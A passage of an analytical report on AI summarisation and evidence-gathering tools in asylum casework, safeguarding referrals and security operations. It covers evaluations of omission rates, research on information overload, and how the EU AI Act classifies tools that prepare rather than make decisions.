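| Caseworkers without it | 15, then 15 | 30 |
| Cases logged with the tool | 334 | 270 |
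| Cases logged without it | 95 | 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |

The summary tool cut transcript review by 23 minutes per case, or 32%. That implies review took about 72 minutes without the tool and 49 with it, so caseworkers still spent a long time on the transcript. Policy search saved caseworkers about 12 minutes before the interview and 25 while writing the decision.

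Caseworkers reported all these times themselves. Both groups logged their own cases, so this is less of a problem than asking people to guess how much time a tool saves them, which hospital doctors overestimated. But people who know they are testing a time-saving tool may still round down their times. The Home Office chose the units for their availability and did not report assigning caseworkers to the groups at random.

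Caseworkers with the policy search tool logged an average of 5.4 cases each, and those without it logged 7.1. There is no sign in these figures that saving 37 minutes per case let people handle more cases, though the groups may have had different duties, or some people may have logged only part of their work.

Reviewers spot-checked some decisions from each pilot and upheld a similar share with and without the tool. They did not attribute any of the failures in the summary pilot to the summaries. The Home Office concluded that neither tool had affected the quality of decisions, but it did not say how many decisions the reviewers had checked. Even if they had checked every logged case in the summary pilot, they could have reliably detected only a fall in satisfactory decisions from about 54%, a typical level at the time, to about 38% or lower. If they had checked 50 decisions from each group,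 they could have reliably detected only a fall to about 26% or lower.

### Faulty summaries never reached caseworkers

The pilot's main weakness, which a larger sample would not have fixed, is that technical specialists reviewed all the summaries before caseworkers saw any and removed the 9% they judged inaccurate or incomplete. Caseworkers handled those claims in the usual way. The pilot therefore tested whether caseworkers decide well with summaries that specialists have already approved. It provided almost no evidence about what happens when a caseworker receives a bad summary, which is the main risk of using the tool.

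The removal may also have made the tool look faster than it was. Long or confused interviews are probably harder to summarise, so the cases that remained may have been easier than average. The 23-minute saving also leaves out the specialists' time, which could easily exceed it if they read each transcript to look for omissions.

The 9% figure, like omission rates in hospital studies, depends on how thoroughly the specialists checked. Some faults probably remained in the summaries that passed. 23% of users said they were not fully confident in what they read.

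The Home Office interviewed 11 caseworkers after the second phase, and none thought the summary had influenced their decision or could do so. This is weak evidence, because a caseworker cannot report the influence of a fact they never saw, and people are often unaware of what shaped their judgement. The caseworkers' view is also hard to reconcile with the survey, in which 77% of the 26 respondents said the summary helped them understand the case quickly.

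The Home Office could have used the rejected summaries to compare decisions made with the faulty and corrected versions. Using closed cases would have put no claimant at risk.

### How the Home Office measures a good decision

The pilots relied on Calibre, the Home Office's system for scoring casework. John Tuckett, the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration, describes how it works in *An inspection of asylum casework* (2026) and gives the scores for about 3,000 routinely sampled decisions in the year to October 2025.

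| Score | Meaning | Share of decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Less than 20% minor errors | 39% |
| 2 | 20% or more minor errors | 15% |
| 3 | At least one significant error | 23% |
| 4 | At least one critical error, but the outcome is probably correct | 18% |
| 5 | At least one critical error, and the outcome is probably wrong or the error concerns a special policy such as safeguarding | 6% |

Scores of 1 and 2 count as satisfactory. Most of the scale measures how well the caseworker handled and explained the case, and only the last score covers decisions that are probably wrong. If a tool doubled the share of decisions with that score from 6% to 12%, reviewers would need to check about 350 decisions in each group to have a good chance of noticing the increase. The summary pilot logged only 95 decisions in its comparison group.

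The scores are not very reliable either. The inspectors calculated that 54% of decisions were satisfactory, while the Home Office's own analysis of the same period gave 62%, and the two could not reconcile their figures. Senior caseworkers were supposed to recheck the work of the technical specialists who do the scoring, but some units had not done so. In the units that had, the rechecks found only 38% of the specialists' assessments of decisions satisfactory.

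In 2025, a central Home Office team looked more closely at 47 decisions to grant asylum and found that 37 (79%) did not contain enough evidence to decide the claim. The sample was small and covered only grants, but the gap between 79% and 6% is so wide that routine scoring probably misses many doubtful decisions.

Appeals could provide another measure. Newswav's *Home Office use of AI in asylum cases could be unlawful* cites a Refugee Council analysis in which 36% of the appeals that judges decided were successful. A successful appeal doesn't always mean the first decision was unreasonable, because the judge may hear evidence the caseworker never had. Appeals also reveal little about wrongly granted claims. They are still the closest thing caseworkers have to the early feedback employers get from new staff, but Tuckett reports that the Home Office had been unable to send appeal results back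 to its units since it changed computer systems.

### Why a small detail can decide a claim

Many claimants have no witness or document to support their account, so the caseworker must decide whether to believe them. *Beyond Proof*, a 2013 study by the UN refugee agency, sets out the usual indicators of credibility, which include whether the account is detailed enough, consistent with itself, consistent with reliable information about the country, and plausible. A sentence or two can change a caseworker's view on any of these.

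Inconsistency is a poor sign of lying, however. In a study published in the *British Medical Journal* in 2002, Jane Herlihy, Peter Scragg and Stuart Turner interviewed Kosovan and Bosnian refugees twice about the same events. The refugees already had permission to stay in Britain, so they had little reason to invent anything, yet discrepancies between their accounts were common. Discrepancies occurred more often in peripheral details than in central ones, and among people with severe post-traumatic stress, they increased with the time between interviews.

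A single discrepancy can matter a lot, as an invented example shows. Suppose a caseworker thinks there is a 60% chance that a claimant is telling the truth, then notices two different dates for the same arrest. If 30% of truthful claimants and 60% of untruthful ones contradict themselves in this way, the caseworker's estimate should fall to 43%.

That change could decide the case. Under the Nationality and Borders Act 2022, the caseworker must first decide whether it is more likely than not that the claimant has the religion, political opinion or other characteristic that they say puts them in danger, and that they really fear persecution because of it. If that decision depends on whether the caseworker believes the account of the arrest, the claimant passes at 60% and fails at 43%. A claimant could therefore lose because the summary left out their explanation, such as a mix-up between two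 calendars.

Summaries can weaken the other indicators too. A summary may reduce a vivid account of a prison cell to "the claimant was detained and mistreated", which makes the claimant sound vague. Johari (2026) argues that a search tool retrieves existing words, whereas a generative model rewrites testimony and compresses culturally specific accounts into schematic prose. For example, a claimant might use the same word for a brother and a cousin. If "brother" appears in the summary and "cousin" in the claimant's statement, the caseworker may see a contradiction that the original words would have explained.

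The error can also favour the claimant. A fluent summary may hide a real contradiction that the caseworker should have asked about, making a false account easier to believe. Whichever side the error favours, the missing words may look trivial to someone writing a general summary, because they matter only when compared with another part of the file.

Some evidence never comes out in the interview, so even a perfect AI summary would omit it. Tuckett's inspectors found interviews in which caseworkers had asked claimants to keep their answers short or had not properly explored important facts. Most caseworkers who answered the inspectors' survey thought the two-hour target was too short for a thorough interview.

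### The government's case for the tools

The Home Office made policy search available to all asylum caseworkers by July 2025, and interview summaries followed on 27 April 2026. In a written answer the next day, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* (2026), the minister Alex Norris said that caseworkers could not use the summary tool to decide a claim and had to read all the evidence before deciding. Routine quality checks cover whether caseworkers considered every document submitted in support of the claim.

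There is a good argument for this approach. Transcripts are long, and caseworkers who read them unaided often produce unsatisfactory decisions. In Tuckett's survey, 73% of caseworkers also said they often or always used the "interview-decide" model, in which the same person conducts the interview and makes the decision. In those cases, the summary reminds them of a conversation they took part in, so they have a fair chance of noticing if it leaves out something important.

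Tuckett's inspectors found that staff had used ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot inappropriately in interviews and decision letters. An official tool may also replace this use, and is probably safer than pasting testimony into a public chatbot because its queries are logged and a department is responsible for it.

Caseworkers who interviewed a claimant can compare the AI summary with their own memory, but this safeguard weakens when staff leave. From April 2024 to May 2025, caseworkers left at an annual rate of 42%, typically after about 11 months in the job. Someone who takes over a departed colleague's case has no memory of the claimant to check the summary against, yet the summary would save them the most time.

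Critics see a contradiction in promising that caseworkers will read everything and also save 23 minutes. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, points out that those minutes came from reviewing the transcript and concludes that the summary saves time only to the extent that it replaces the record. That is likely but not certain, because a caseworker might read the whole transcript once and then use the summary instead of rereading it. The Home Office could use computer logs to see how long caseworkers keep the transcript open and how much of it they view.

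Reading the transcript is also different from checking the summary against it. *AI in Asylum Decisions* (Alsherif and Deen, 2026) says that caseworkers have no duty to make that check. A caseworker could read every page while looking mainly for the points the summary raised.

### How many summaries fail in everyday use

The Home Office no longer reviews every summary before a caseworker sees it, and its subject specialists check a sample instead. The results of these checks became public in autumn 2026 through replies to freedom of information requests. Open Rights Group used them in *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, which it published in October after a six-month investigation.

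| Check | Summaries reviewed | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 pilot | All, number not published | 9% |
| First review, April–July 2026 | 203 | 45 (22%) |
| Second review of failed or flagged summaries | 56 | 30 (54%) |

Of the 203 summaries, 139 passed the first review, 45 failed, and 19 were in neither group. Thirty summaries, or 15% of the total, failed the second review. If all 45 failures went to a second review, the specialists must have reversed at least 15 of them. So even experts who had the transcript often disagreed about whether a summary was good enough.

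*Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*, a news report by the Electronic Immigration Network, quotes the group's conclusion that failure rates of 15% and 22% are significantly higher than the pilot's 9%. The rates are higher, but they are based on different definitions of failure. In the pilot, specialists rejected summaries that were inaccurate or missing information. In a September 2026 reply that Illingworth quotes, the Home Office says a summary now fails if specialists consider it "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or give it 2 or less for factual consistency. Under these criteria, an accurate summary could fail because it isn't useful, and one that omits something important could pass.

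A separate criterion, relevance, covers whether the summary left out the most important facts from the interview. Specialists score it, but a low score does not make a summary fail. They may well call a summary with an obvious omission "not useful", so the test probably catches some omissions. However, a summary could help a caseworker navigate a claim and still lack the one sentence that explains a contradiction. Nobody outside the Home Office can tell how often this happens, because it has not published the relevance scores.

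Open Rights Group also reports that specialists checked only 0.3% of summaries. This figure comes from dividing the 203 summaries checked by an estimated total of about 70,000, which is four times the 17,515 cases the Home Office handles in an average month. But that estimate counts cases handled, not summaries produced, and the tool was in general use for only about three of the four months. Tuckett also reports that fewer than 50,000 people were waiting for a first decision in November 2025, so the tool is unlikely to have summarised 70,000 interviews by the following July. If it produced 20,000 summaries, the specialists checked about 1%.

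The share checked has little effect on the accuracy of the estimated failure rate. If the Home Office chose the 203 summaries at random, the true rate of first-review failures is probably between 17% and 28%, whether the total was 20,000 or 70,000. The small share matters because checking also protected claimants. In the pilot, specialists stopped every summary they found faulty, but now nearly all summaries reach caseworkers without a specialist's review.

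Caseworkers can report a bad summary by email, but the Home Office received only seven reports in four months. Given the specialists' results, there were probably far more bad summaries, which caseworkers may have missed or been too busy to report. Policy search now gets even less scrutiny. In August 2026, the minister Anna Turley confirmed that specialists had stopped testing it, although Norris had said in April that testing continued.

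Open Rights Group also questions whether the tools have sped up the system. It calculated that the Home Office made about 42% fewer first decisions per month after April 2026 than in the same period of 2025, and that the average wait between interview and decision rose by 29%. These figures do not show that the tools caused delays. The backlog had already shrunk, so fewer cases may have been ready to decide, and staff numbers may have changed.

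More evidence may come. Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026) says the Chief Inspector's office has asked Open Rights Group for information while choosing next year's inspections, and that the Home Office has promised updated evaluations. But details of the original pilots may stay private, because the Information Commissioner ruled in June that the department could withhold information about how it had evaluated those pilots (ICO, *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)*, 2026).

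### Whether claimants should see the summary

Claimants are the most likely to spot an omission. They can correct the record of their interview, but they don't see the AI summary, and Turley confirmed that the Home Office does not specifically tell them it has used AI.

In March 2026, Open Rights Group published a legal opinion it had commissioned from the barristers Robin Allen, Dee Masters and Joshua Jackson. They argued that claimants have a right to know about the tools and to receive the summaries, and that withholding this information is probably unlawful. EIN's *Legal opinion argues Home Office's use of AI in determining asylum claims* reports their further argument that a caseworker who relies on a summary may overlook relevant evidence or base the decision on a factual mistake, either of which could make the decision unlawful. They also argued that the Home Office may have had a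 duty to investigate the tools' effect on decisions before using them, and they did not think it had done so adequately. The pilots did not test faulty summaries, which supports their view. The opinion is legal advice to a campaigning organisation, not a court ruling.

If the Home Office showed claimants the summary, many would need an interpreter, and each correction would take a caseworker's time. Some claimants might try to improve their story instead of correcting the summary, though a caseworker could deal with this by requiring them to point to the relevant passage in the transcript. The Home Office could try showing claimants the summary in a few hundred cases and count how often they found an important omission. This would also give a much better estimate of the omission rate than the current sample does.

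### Summaries of safeguarding referrals

The Disclosure and Barring Service (DBS), another British public body, has adopted a similar tool with some of the features that the asylum pilot lacked. The DBS keeps lists of people who are barred from working with children or vulnerable adults. Employers and others refer people who may pose a risk to it. At the initial assessment, DBS staff consider whether there is evidence of harmful conduct or a risk of harm, and whether the person has worked, or might work, in the jobs the lists cover. Cases that meet the criteria go on to a fuller assessment.

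Since 2026, an AI system has prepared summaries for the caseworkers who first look at referrals. *An AI Now Reads the Referrals That Decide Who Works With Children* (Illingworth, 2026) quotes the tool's official transparency record, which the government published in October. The summary appears when a caseworker first opens a referral that arrived through the online portal. Each point has a citation to its source document, so the summary is easier to check than those in the asylum pilot. According to the record, caseworkers still review the evidence and make every decision.

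One AI model searches the documents for relevant passages, another captions images, and a third writes the summary. Automated checks then test whether the summary follows from the passages the search found. These checks can catch a fabrication, but not a serious allegation left out because the search missed the page it was on.

The DBS lists excessive reliance on summaries as a risk. Its remedies are training, guidance, mandatory review of the source documents, management oversight and quality checks. About 16 caseworkers share roughly 1,200 referrals a month, or three or four each per working day, so they may have time to read the documents properly when the files are short. The record includes no accuracy figure or measure of how much caseworkers read.

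The DBS tested the tool on invented data, then on 15 redacted training cases of up to 60 pages each, and finally on about 140 real cases. That is too few to reliably reveal a rare but serious fault. If the tool left a decisive fact out of 1% of summaries, there would be about a one in four chance that the fault appeared in none of the 140 cases. In regular use, it would affect about 12 referrals a month.

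The likely harm also depends on whether the summary adds a false statement or misses an allegation. Before adding someone to a list, the DBS sends them the information it is relying on and gives them eight weeks to respond, so they can challenge a false statement. But if a caseworker closes a referral because both they and the summary missed an allegation, the person under suspicion has no reason to object, and the child or adult at risk may never know about the referral.

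## Security and intelligence analysts who gather context as they investigate

Analysts in a security operations centre watch an organisation's computer systems for break-ins. Unlike a caseworker who opens an asylum file or a recruiter with a vacancy to fill, they often don't know at the start what question they need to answer. They begin with an automatic alert, such as a login at an odd hour, and each thing they find changes what they need to look for next. An AI system that gathers context for them has to judge which facts matter before anyone knows what the question will be.

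The case for giving analysts some help is still strong, because they get more alerts than anyone can investigate by hand. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) reports that analysts in large operations process tens of thousands of alerts a day, and that only a negligible fraction of these are real break-ins.

### What analysts asked GPT-4

*LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) examines how 45 analysts at the security company eSentire used GPT-4 during live investigations. The analysts sent it 3,090 queries between May 2023 and March 2024. In 31% of these, they asked for help with computer commands, typically by pasting one in and asking what it did. Another 22% were requests to write or improve text, such as the description of an incident, and 11% concerned code. The analysts asked for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious, in only about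 4% of queries.

The researchers conclude that analysts prefer evidence to recommendations, and suggest that investigation tools should show log excerpts by default and leave out labels such as "malicious". The fact-checking experiment gives some support to that design, since quotations helped and wrong verdicts did harm. But the 4% is weak evidence of what analysts prefer, because an analyst who wanted a verdict on a whole incident could not show it to GPT-4. The model had no access to the internet or to the company's internal systems, and the company barred staff from giving it confidential data.

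Analysts also received more judgements than they requested. When they asked what a command did, GPT-4's replies often pointed out suspicious behaviour, and many included risks and suggested next steps. The number of requests for verdicts may therefore understate the model's influence on analysts.

At eSentire, analysts found the evidence with their own tools and the model explained pieces of it, almost the reverse of the division of work in the asylum pilots. The study therefore offers little evidence about what happens when an AI system does the searching. It also did not measure the quality of decisions. Singh and colleagues had no data on how quickly analysts worked, whether GPT-4's answers were right or whether the investigations reached the right conclusion. In *AI cybersecurity study*, CSIRO, the Australian research agency behind the work, announces a follow-up with two years of data,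 but the follow-up's stated aims concern productivity and changing use.

### Measurements of accuracy

Other research comes somewhat closer to testing the final decision. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes an experiment by Kramer and colleagues with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents. Summaries that a model wrote alone often left out critical details or contained mistakes, while summaries that analysts wrote with a model's help could save effort and read better. This supports keeping analysts involved in the writing, but the experiment tested the summaries, not the decisions based on them. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) proposes an experiment in which 40 people would sort alerts with different forms of help, but leaves it to future work.

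A small experiment in financial regulation measured whether people reached the right answer. In *Detecting Corporate AI-Washing via Cross-Modal Semantic Inconsistency Learning* (2026), 14 analysts from two Chinese provincial securities bureaus looked for companies that had exaggerated their use of AI. Some had only their standard tools, while others also had reports in which an AI system set out evidence about individual claims. The share of offenders found was 28.3 percentage points higher among analysts with the reports, who also finished 43.1% sooner. There was no significant difference in false accusations.

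That is a large gain, and the regulators said the evidence on individual claims helped them more than a verdict on a whole document would have. But only 14 people took part, so a few unusually good analysts in one group could account for much of the gain. The task also suited the tool, because the regulators knew from the start what they were looking for.

For routine alerts, the AI system working alone may be the hardest baseline to beat. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), GPT-5 sorted alerts from two public datasets and recognised 52 of 55 real attacks and all 80 false alarms. Newer models probably do better. However, even with a perfect score on 80 false alarms, the true error rate could still be nearly 4%, which would mean almost 400 needless investigations for every 10,000 false alarms. The three missed attacks matter more, because an analyst who receives only the alerts the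 system classifies as serious would never see them.

### How searching and interpreting feed each other

The four-stage model used by human-factors researchers places information gathering before analysis. In 2005, Peter Pirolli and Stuart Card described intelligence analysis differently. *Assisting People to Become Independent Learners in the Analysis of Intelligence* (Pirolli, 2006) explains that the work has two loops. In the foraging loop, analysts search for information, filter it, and read and extract what seems useful. In the sensemaking loop, they build the explanation that best fits what they have found.

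Each loop changes the other, because new evidence can suggest an explanation, and a new explanation can lead the analyst to look for evidence that seemed irrelevant an hour earlier. Pirolli calls the model notional, and his team's study of analysts rested on ten interviews, so the model is better read as a description of the work than as a tested theory. But if it is roughly right, nobody can finish gathering evidence and then hand it over to be interpreted, because some of the interpreting has to happen before the gathering can finish.

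In a hypothetical investigation, someone logs in to a sales manager's account from Lisbon at 2:10 a.m. The manager normally works in Leeds, so the security software raises an alert. An AI system gathers context and reports that the password and login code were correct and that the manager's calendar shows a conference in Lisbon that week. The analyst prepares to close the alert.

The log also shows that someone registered a new phone the previous afternoon to receive the account's login codes. People often replace their phones, and the alert was about a location, so the system left this out of its report. The analyst then sends the manager a routine message to confirm the trip. The manager replies that they are in Lisbon and apologises for the delay, explaining that their old phone's battery keeps dying.

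Someone still using an old phone has probably not registered a new one, so the log entry now suggests that an intruder registered the new phone to receive the codes.

Suppose that 10,000 alerts resemble this one, with a trip that seems to explain the login, and that ten of them are break-ins. In five of the ten, the intruder registered a new phone. The log also shows a new phone in 295 of the harmless cases. In 290 of those, the employee really had changed phones, and no other employee in the 10,000 cases had.

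| What the analyst knows, besides the trip | Matching alerts | Break-ins among them | Chance of a break-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 10,000 | 10 | 0.1% |
| The log shows a new phone | 300 | 5 | 1.7% |
| The employee still has the old phone | 9,710 | 10 | 0.1% |
| Both | 10 | 5 | 50% |

The log line and the remark about the battery are significant only together, because the remark alone is small talk and the log line alone is one of 300, nearly all of them harmless. A system that set its criteria for relevance when the alert arrived would have had a good reason to drop the line, and a reviewer grading its report that night might not have counted the omission as an error.

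### Asking the system again

An analyst with an AI system can always ask it more questions. After reading the manager's reply, the analyst could ask whether anyone had recently registered a new phone on the account and get the answer in seconds, since the original log still exists. This is an advantage over a chatbot's interview with a patient, where there may be no answer to look up if nobody asked the question.

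But the analyst has to think of the question before closing the alert, which requires knowing that intruders register phones and seeing that a complaint about a battery is relevant. An analyst who had scrolled past the line earlier would only need to recognise its importance, which is usually easier than thinking of the possibility unprompted. Even then, a tired analyst can look at a line without taking it in.

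The eSentire records offer limited evidence of how far analysts follow up. Singh and colleagues found 532 conversations in which an analyst sent more than one query on the same subject, and 75% of them ended after two or three. Many of the questions were probably simple enough that this was sufficient, and GPT-4 could not have searched the logs anyway. Still, a safeguard that relies on persistent questioning would require analysts to ask more questions than they did in most of these conversations.

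Newer systems can do the repeated searching themselves. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* describes a test in which an AI agent starts from one alert and searches a live collection of logs before deciding whether to escalate it. The paper also discusses running several independent investigations and taking the majority decision. This should help when a single run overlooks something by chance, but much less if every run finds the Lisbon conference, accepts it as the explanation and stops.

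An agent that chooses its own next search interprets the evidence as it goes. Like a chatbot that questions patients according to its current list of diagnoses, it will search hardest where its leading explanation points. If it then hands over a report without a verdict, the analyst formally makes the decision, but from evidence the agent collected guided by that explanation. The agent also can't use the remark about the battery unless the analyst thinks it worth passing on.

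It may be better to have the system look for evidence about several explanations from the start. Intelligence analysts do this with a method called the analysis of competing hypotheses, in which they list possible explanations and evidence in a table and try to disprove each explanation. For the Lisbon login, a system that had listed "stolen password" beside "business trip" would have had a reason to look for new phones. Pirolli cites an experiment by Cheikes and colleagues in which people using the method distorted evidence less than those who didn't, although everyone still favoured evidence for what they already believed. The benefit was smaller for experts, which is discouraging for a tool meant for professionals.

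Keeping more evidence also makes reports longer. In the example, the line about the phone would appear in only 3% of reports. If the system checked for 40 equally common signs, the average report would contain about one extra line. With 1,000 signs, it would contain about 30 extra lines, almost all of them irrelevant, and reading the report would be much like reading a log.

### More facts and more confidence

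Longer reports can do harm even when people read them. The psychologist Paul Slovic showed this in 1973 with eight experienced horse-race handicappers, who predict race results. Richards Heuer, a former CIA analyst, describes the experiment in *Do You Really Need More Information?*, a chapter of his book *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Center for the Study of Intelligence, 1999).

Slovic gave the handicappers a list of 88 facts that a racing chart might contain about a horse, such as the weight it would carry and its jockey's record. Each handicapper chose the 5 facts they would most want, then the 10, 20 and 40 they would most want. Slovic then gave them 40 past races in which he had made the horses unidentifiable. They predicted the results of each race four times, first with their 5 chosen facts about each horse, then with 10, 20 and 40, and stated their confidence each time.

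On average, the eight participants were no more accurate with 40 facts than with five. Two improved, three got worse and three stayed the same. But all eight became steadily more confident. Their confidence matched their accuracy well when they had five facts, but they were overconfident by the time they had 40.

Heuer reports a similar result from an experiment in which 32 psychologists read a man's case history in four parts and answered the same 25 questions about his personality after each. Their confidence rose strongly, but their accuracy hardly improved. An AI system makes it easier for analysts to gain confidence without gaining accuracy, because it can supply 40 facts as readily as five. The extra material may lead an analyst to close a case that still needed a second opinion.

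The design of Slovic's experiment explains much of its apparent conflict with the Lisbon example, in which one dropped fact was decisive. The handicappers began with the facts they considered most useful and added less important ones later. They also knew what question they had to answer, so no later fact could show that they had been asking the wrong one. The experiment is good evidence that adding minor facts to a settled question increases confidence more than accuracy, but it provides little evidence about investigations in which a new fact changes what the old ones mean. With only eight people predicting 40 races, it could also have missed an improvement of a few percentage points.

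Heuer accepts that more information sometimes helps. More detail about something the analyst has already considered adds little, and neither does a fact that has no real influence on the outcome. Accuracy improves when the analyst learns that an important fact was wrong, or learns which facts are important. He writes that most of the material that reaches intelligence analysts doesn't help them do either.

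He also distinguishes tasks by how much they depend on data. Judging whether a military division is ready for combat depends mostly on having complete and accurate data, because analysts largely agree on what to check and how to combine it. But there is no agreed list of what matters when predicting what a foreign government will do, and two analysts with the same file can reasonably disagree. Training material from the US Joint Military Intelligence College, which Pirolli reproduces, has a similar scale. It runs from finding a fact, where judgement plays the smallest part, to predicting events, where the facts play the smallest part.

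This distinction is a better guide than the profession's name to where AI context-gathering will work. The Philippine recruiters had a list of topics that the firm had set in advance, and the regulators knew what an exaggerated claim looked like. Many security alerts are similar. An analyst loses very little by letting a machine check whether an internet address is on a list of known attackers. The danger is in the minority of alerts that begin as a routine check and turn into something else, because a tool that has worked well on the routine part gives no warning that the task has changed.

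Heuer argues that intelligence analysts usually form a picture first and then choose pieces to fit it, so he criticises the comparison of analysis to a mosaic that becomes clear once enough pieces are collected. He prefers to compare it to medical diagnosis, where a doctor forms several explanations and collects the information that would tell them apart. He cites research in which medical students who stressed thorough collection made less accurate diagnoses than average. This does not prove that collecting less would have helped them, because they may have collected everything for lack of good ideas to test. But it is a reason not to buy a gathering tool on the assumption that a shortage of facts limits the decision.

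### Learning from a finished summary

People may also learn things by searching that they cannot learn from a report. Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun tested a version of this idea in *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025), which covers seven experiments with 10,462 people. They expected people who read a language model's summary to learn less deeply than people who found and combined the sources themselves, even if both groups saw the same facts.

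*Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the first four experiments. In the first, 1,104 people imagined that a friend wanted advice on planting a vegetable garden, learned about the subject from either Google or ChatGPT, and then wrote the advice. The second experiment, with 1,979 people, removed differences in content. Everyone typed one query and received the same information, either as linked websites or as a single summary. In the third, people learned about healthier living from either ordinary Google results or Google's own AI summaries, so the choice of company could not explain the result. Other people then rated the advice from that experiment.

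People who learned from summaries spent less time learning and reported learning fewer new things. They put less thought into their advice and felt less ownership of it. Their advice was shorter and more similar from person to person, and readers were less likely to adopt it. Yun's explanation, in a New Mexico State University (NMSU) announcement, is that ordinary search forces people to form queries, compare sources and combine them, while a summary does that work for them.

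Melumad and Yun found the difference even when the summaries came with live web links, Hedrih reports. Hospital tools rely on similar links for checking. A doctor has more reason to follow them than a paid participant in an experiment, but the result is a reason not to assume that links make up for not having done the search.

It is harder to say whether the people who read summaries would have made worse decisions. Longer and more original advice isn't necessarily more accurate, and there is no single right way to plant a garden. In some professions originality would be a fault, since two caseworkers who read the same file ought to reach similar conclusions. The difference in time also offers a simpler explanation, because people who spend less time on a subject tend to learn less about it, whatever they read, and people use summaries to save time. An experiment in which both groups studied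 for the same amount of time would separate the effect of the summary from the effect of stopping early.

The participants also had little at stake. Hedrih notes that their pay did not depend on the quality of their advice, and the early experiments had them advise an imaginary friend, although later ones found the same pattern with subjects that mattered to them personally. Research on education points the other way. *The calculator analogy* cites four meta-analyses from 2025 in which using language models tended to go with better achievement and knowledge. Students in such studies may use a model to practise or ask questions rather than read one summary and stop. The law students who prepared their first memos with AI, working from the sources themselves, also showed no loss of understanding.

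A security analyst's most valuable knowledge may be a sense of what is normal. Analysts who search logs every day see hundreds of harmless phone registrations, so they may notice one that comes at a strange time or place. They also know which logs were missing and which explanations they tried and abandoned. Reports on individual alerts may convey little of this knowledge, and none of Melumad and Yun's measures would have detected its loss.

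A security centre could preserve some of that knowledge with fairly little effort. From the thousands of alerts it receives each day, it could choose 20 at random and have analysts investigate them from the raw logs before seeing the AI system's report. The analysts would stay in practice, and comparing their notes with the reports would show what the system tends to leave out. Because real break-ins are rare, the centre would also need to include some past or simulated attacks, or the analysts would practise almost entirely on false alarms.

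## Rules that separate preparing a decision from making it

Lawmakers often apply lighter rules to software that prepares a decision than to software that makes one, which seems sensible because a tool that only organises a file cannot itself refuse anyone a benefit or a loan. Rules in Europe, the United States and Canada define the distinction differently, and a tool that selects what an official reads can be classified either way.

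Suppose someone applies for a disability benefit, and their file contains 30 documents. An AI tool writes a one-page summary and ranks the documents by how useful they are for deciding the claim. In one letter, a physiotherapist writes that the claimant can climb stairs on a good day but not on most days. The tool leaves this out of the summary and ranks the letter 23rd. The official reads the summary and the top ten documents, finds a hospital note that the claimant climbed a flight of stairs, and refuses the claim.

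### The EU AI Act's exemption for preparatory tasks

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. A list in the Act, Annex III, covers uses in eight areas, including public benefits, recruitment, asylum and the courts. Article 6(3) exempts a system on that list if it meets any one of four conditions:

- it performs a narrow procedural task
- it improves the result of work that a person has already completed
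- it detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence the completed human assessment without proper human review
- it performs a preparatory task for one of the listed assessments.

A system that profiles people never qualifies. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, reliability or finances.

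Recital 53, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, lists examples of exempt work. Narrow procedural tasks include turning unstructured data into structured data, sorting incoming documents into categories and detecting duplicates. Preparatory tasks include indexing, searching and linking data. The standard is demanding, since an exempt system must not affect the substance, and thereby the outcome, of a decision.

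Most of the official detail comes from the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The Commission published the draft in May and took comments until 23 July, but does not appear to have adopted a final version by early December. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. They include several tools that a benefits official might use:

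| Tool | Draft classification | Commission's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Summarises medical reports | Exempt | The official must review the relevant information in the reports |
| Transcribes and summarises a conversation with the claimant | Exempt | The official is present and can check the summary |
| Answers factual questions, such as the claimant's age | Exempt | It supplies existing facts without evaluating them, and the official must review them |
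| Answers legal questions about the claimant's case | High-risk | The answers materially influence the decision |
| Flags claims for possible errors or fraud | High-risk | A flag can lead to delay, further scrutiny or refusal |

The tool in the example would probably be high-risk because it ranks material. The European Commission does not count scoring or ranking material, or labelling it "useful" or "less useful", as a narrow procedural task. The provider (the company responsible for the tool) could argue that ranking is still preparatory, but the Commission reads the exemptions narrowly. It also assesses connected components as one system, so selling the ranking as a separate module would not exempt it. A tool that ranked documents by how well they showed that the claimant was unfit for work might also be profiling, because it would be evaluating the claimant's health.

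Without the ranking, the summary would probably be exempt, even though it could still omit the physiotherapist's letter. This is hard to reconcile with another of the Commission's examples, a tool for filing visa documents that loses the exemption if it filters out or hides documents. A summariser can leave out nearly everything in a medical report and still be exempt, as long as the official must review the report.

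The exemption for summaries therefore depends on whether officials read more than the summary, which the provider cannot know when it classifies the tool before release. The Commission warns that a provider cannot avoid the high-risk rules simply by requiring human involvement, but accepts that such involvement can help show that a task is preparatory. Physicians in the heart-failure study often relied on the summary alone, and benefits officials with a long queue may do the same. If they do, much of the time saved would come from skipping the reading that justified the exemption.

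Providers assess for themselves whether they qualify for the exemption. They must record the tool's purpose, why Annex III covers it, which condition it meets and why it does not profile anyone. The Commission's list includes no test of how people decide with the tool, although the exemption depends on the claim that the tool does not change those decisions in substance. Authorities can reclassify a tool and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules, but they would need a reason to investigate.

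The claimant also loses two rights when the summary is exempt. Under Article 26, an organisation must tell people when it uses an Annex III high-risk system to help make decisions about them. Article 86 entitles them to an explanation of the system's role if a decision based on its output significantly affects them. Without these rights, the claimant may have no reason to suspect that a tool left out the letter.

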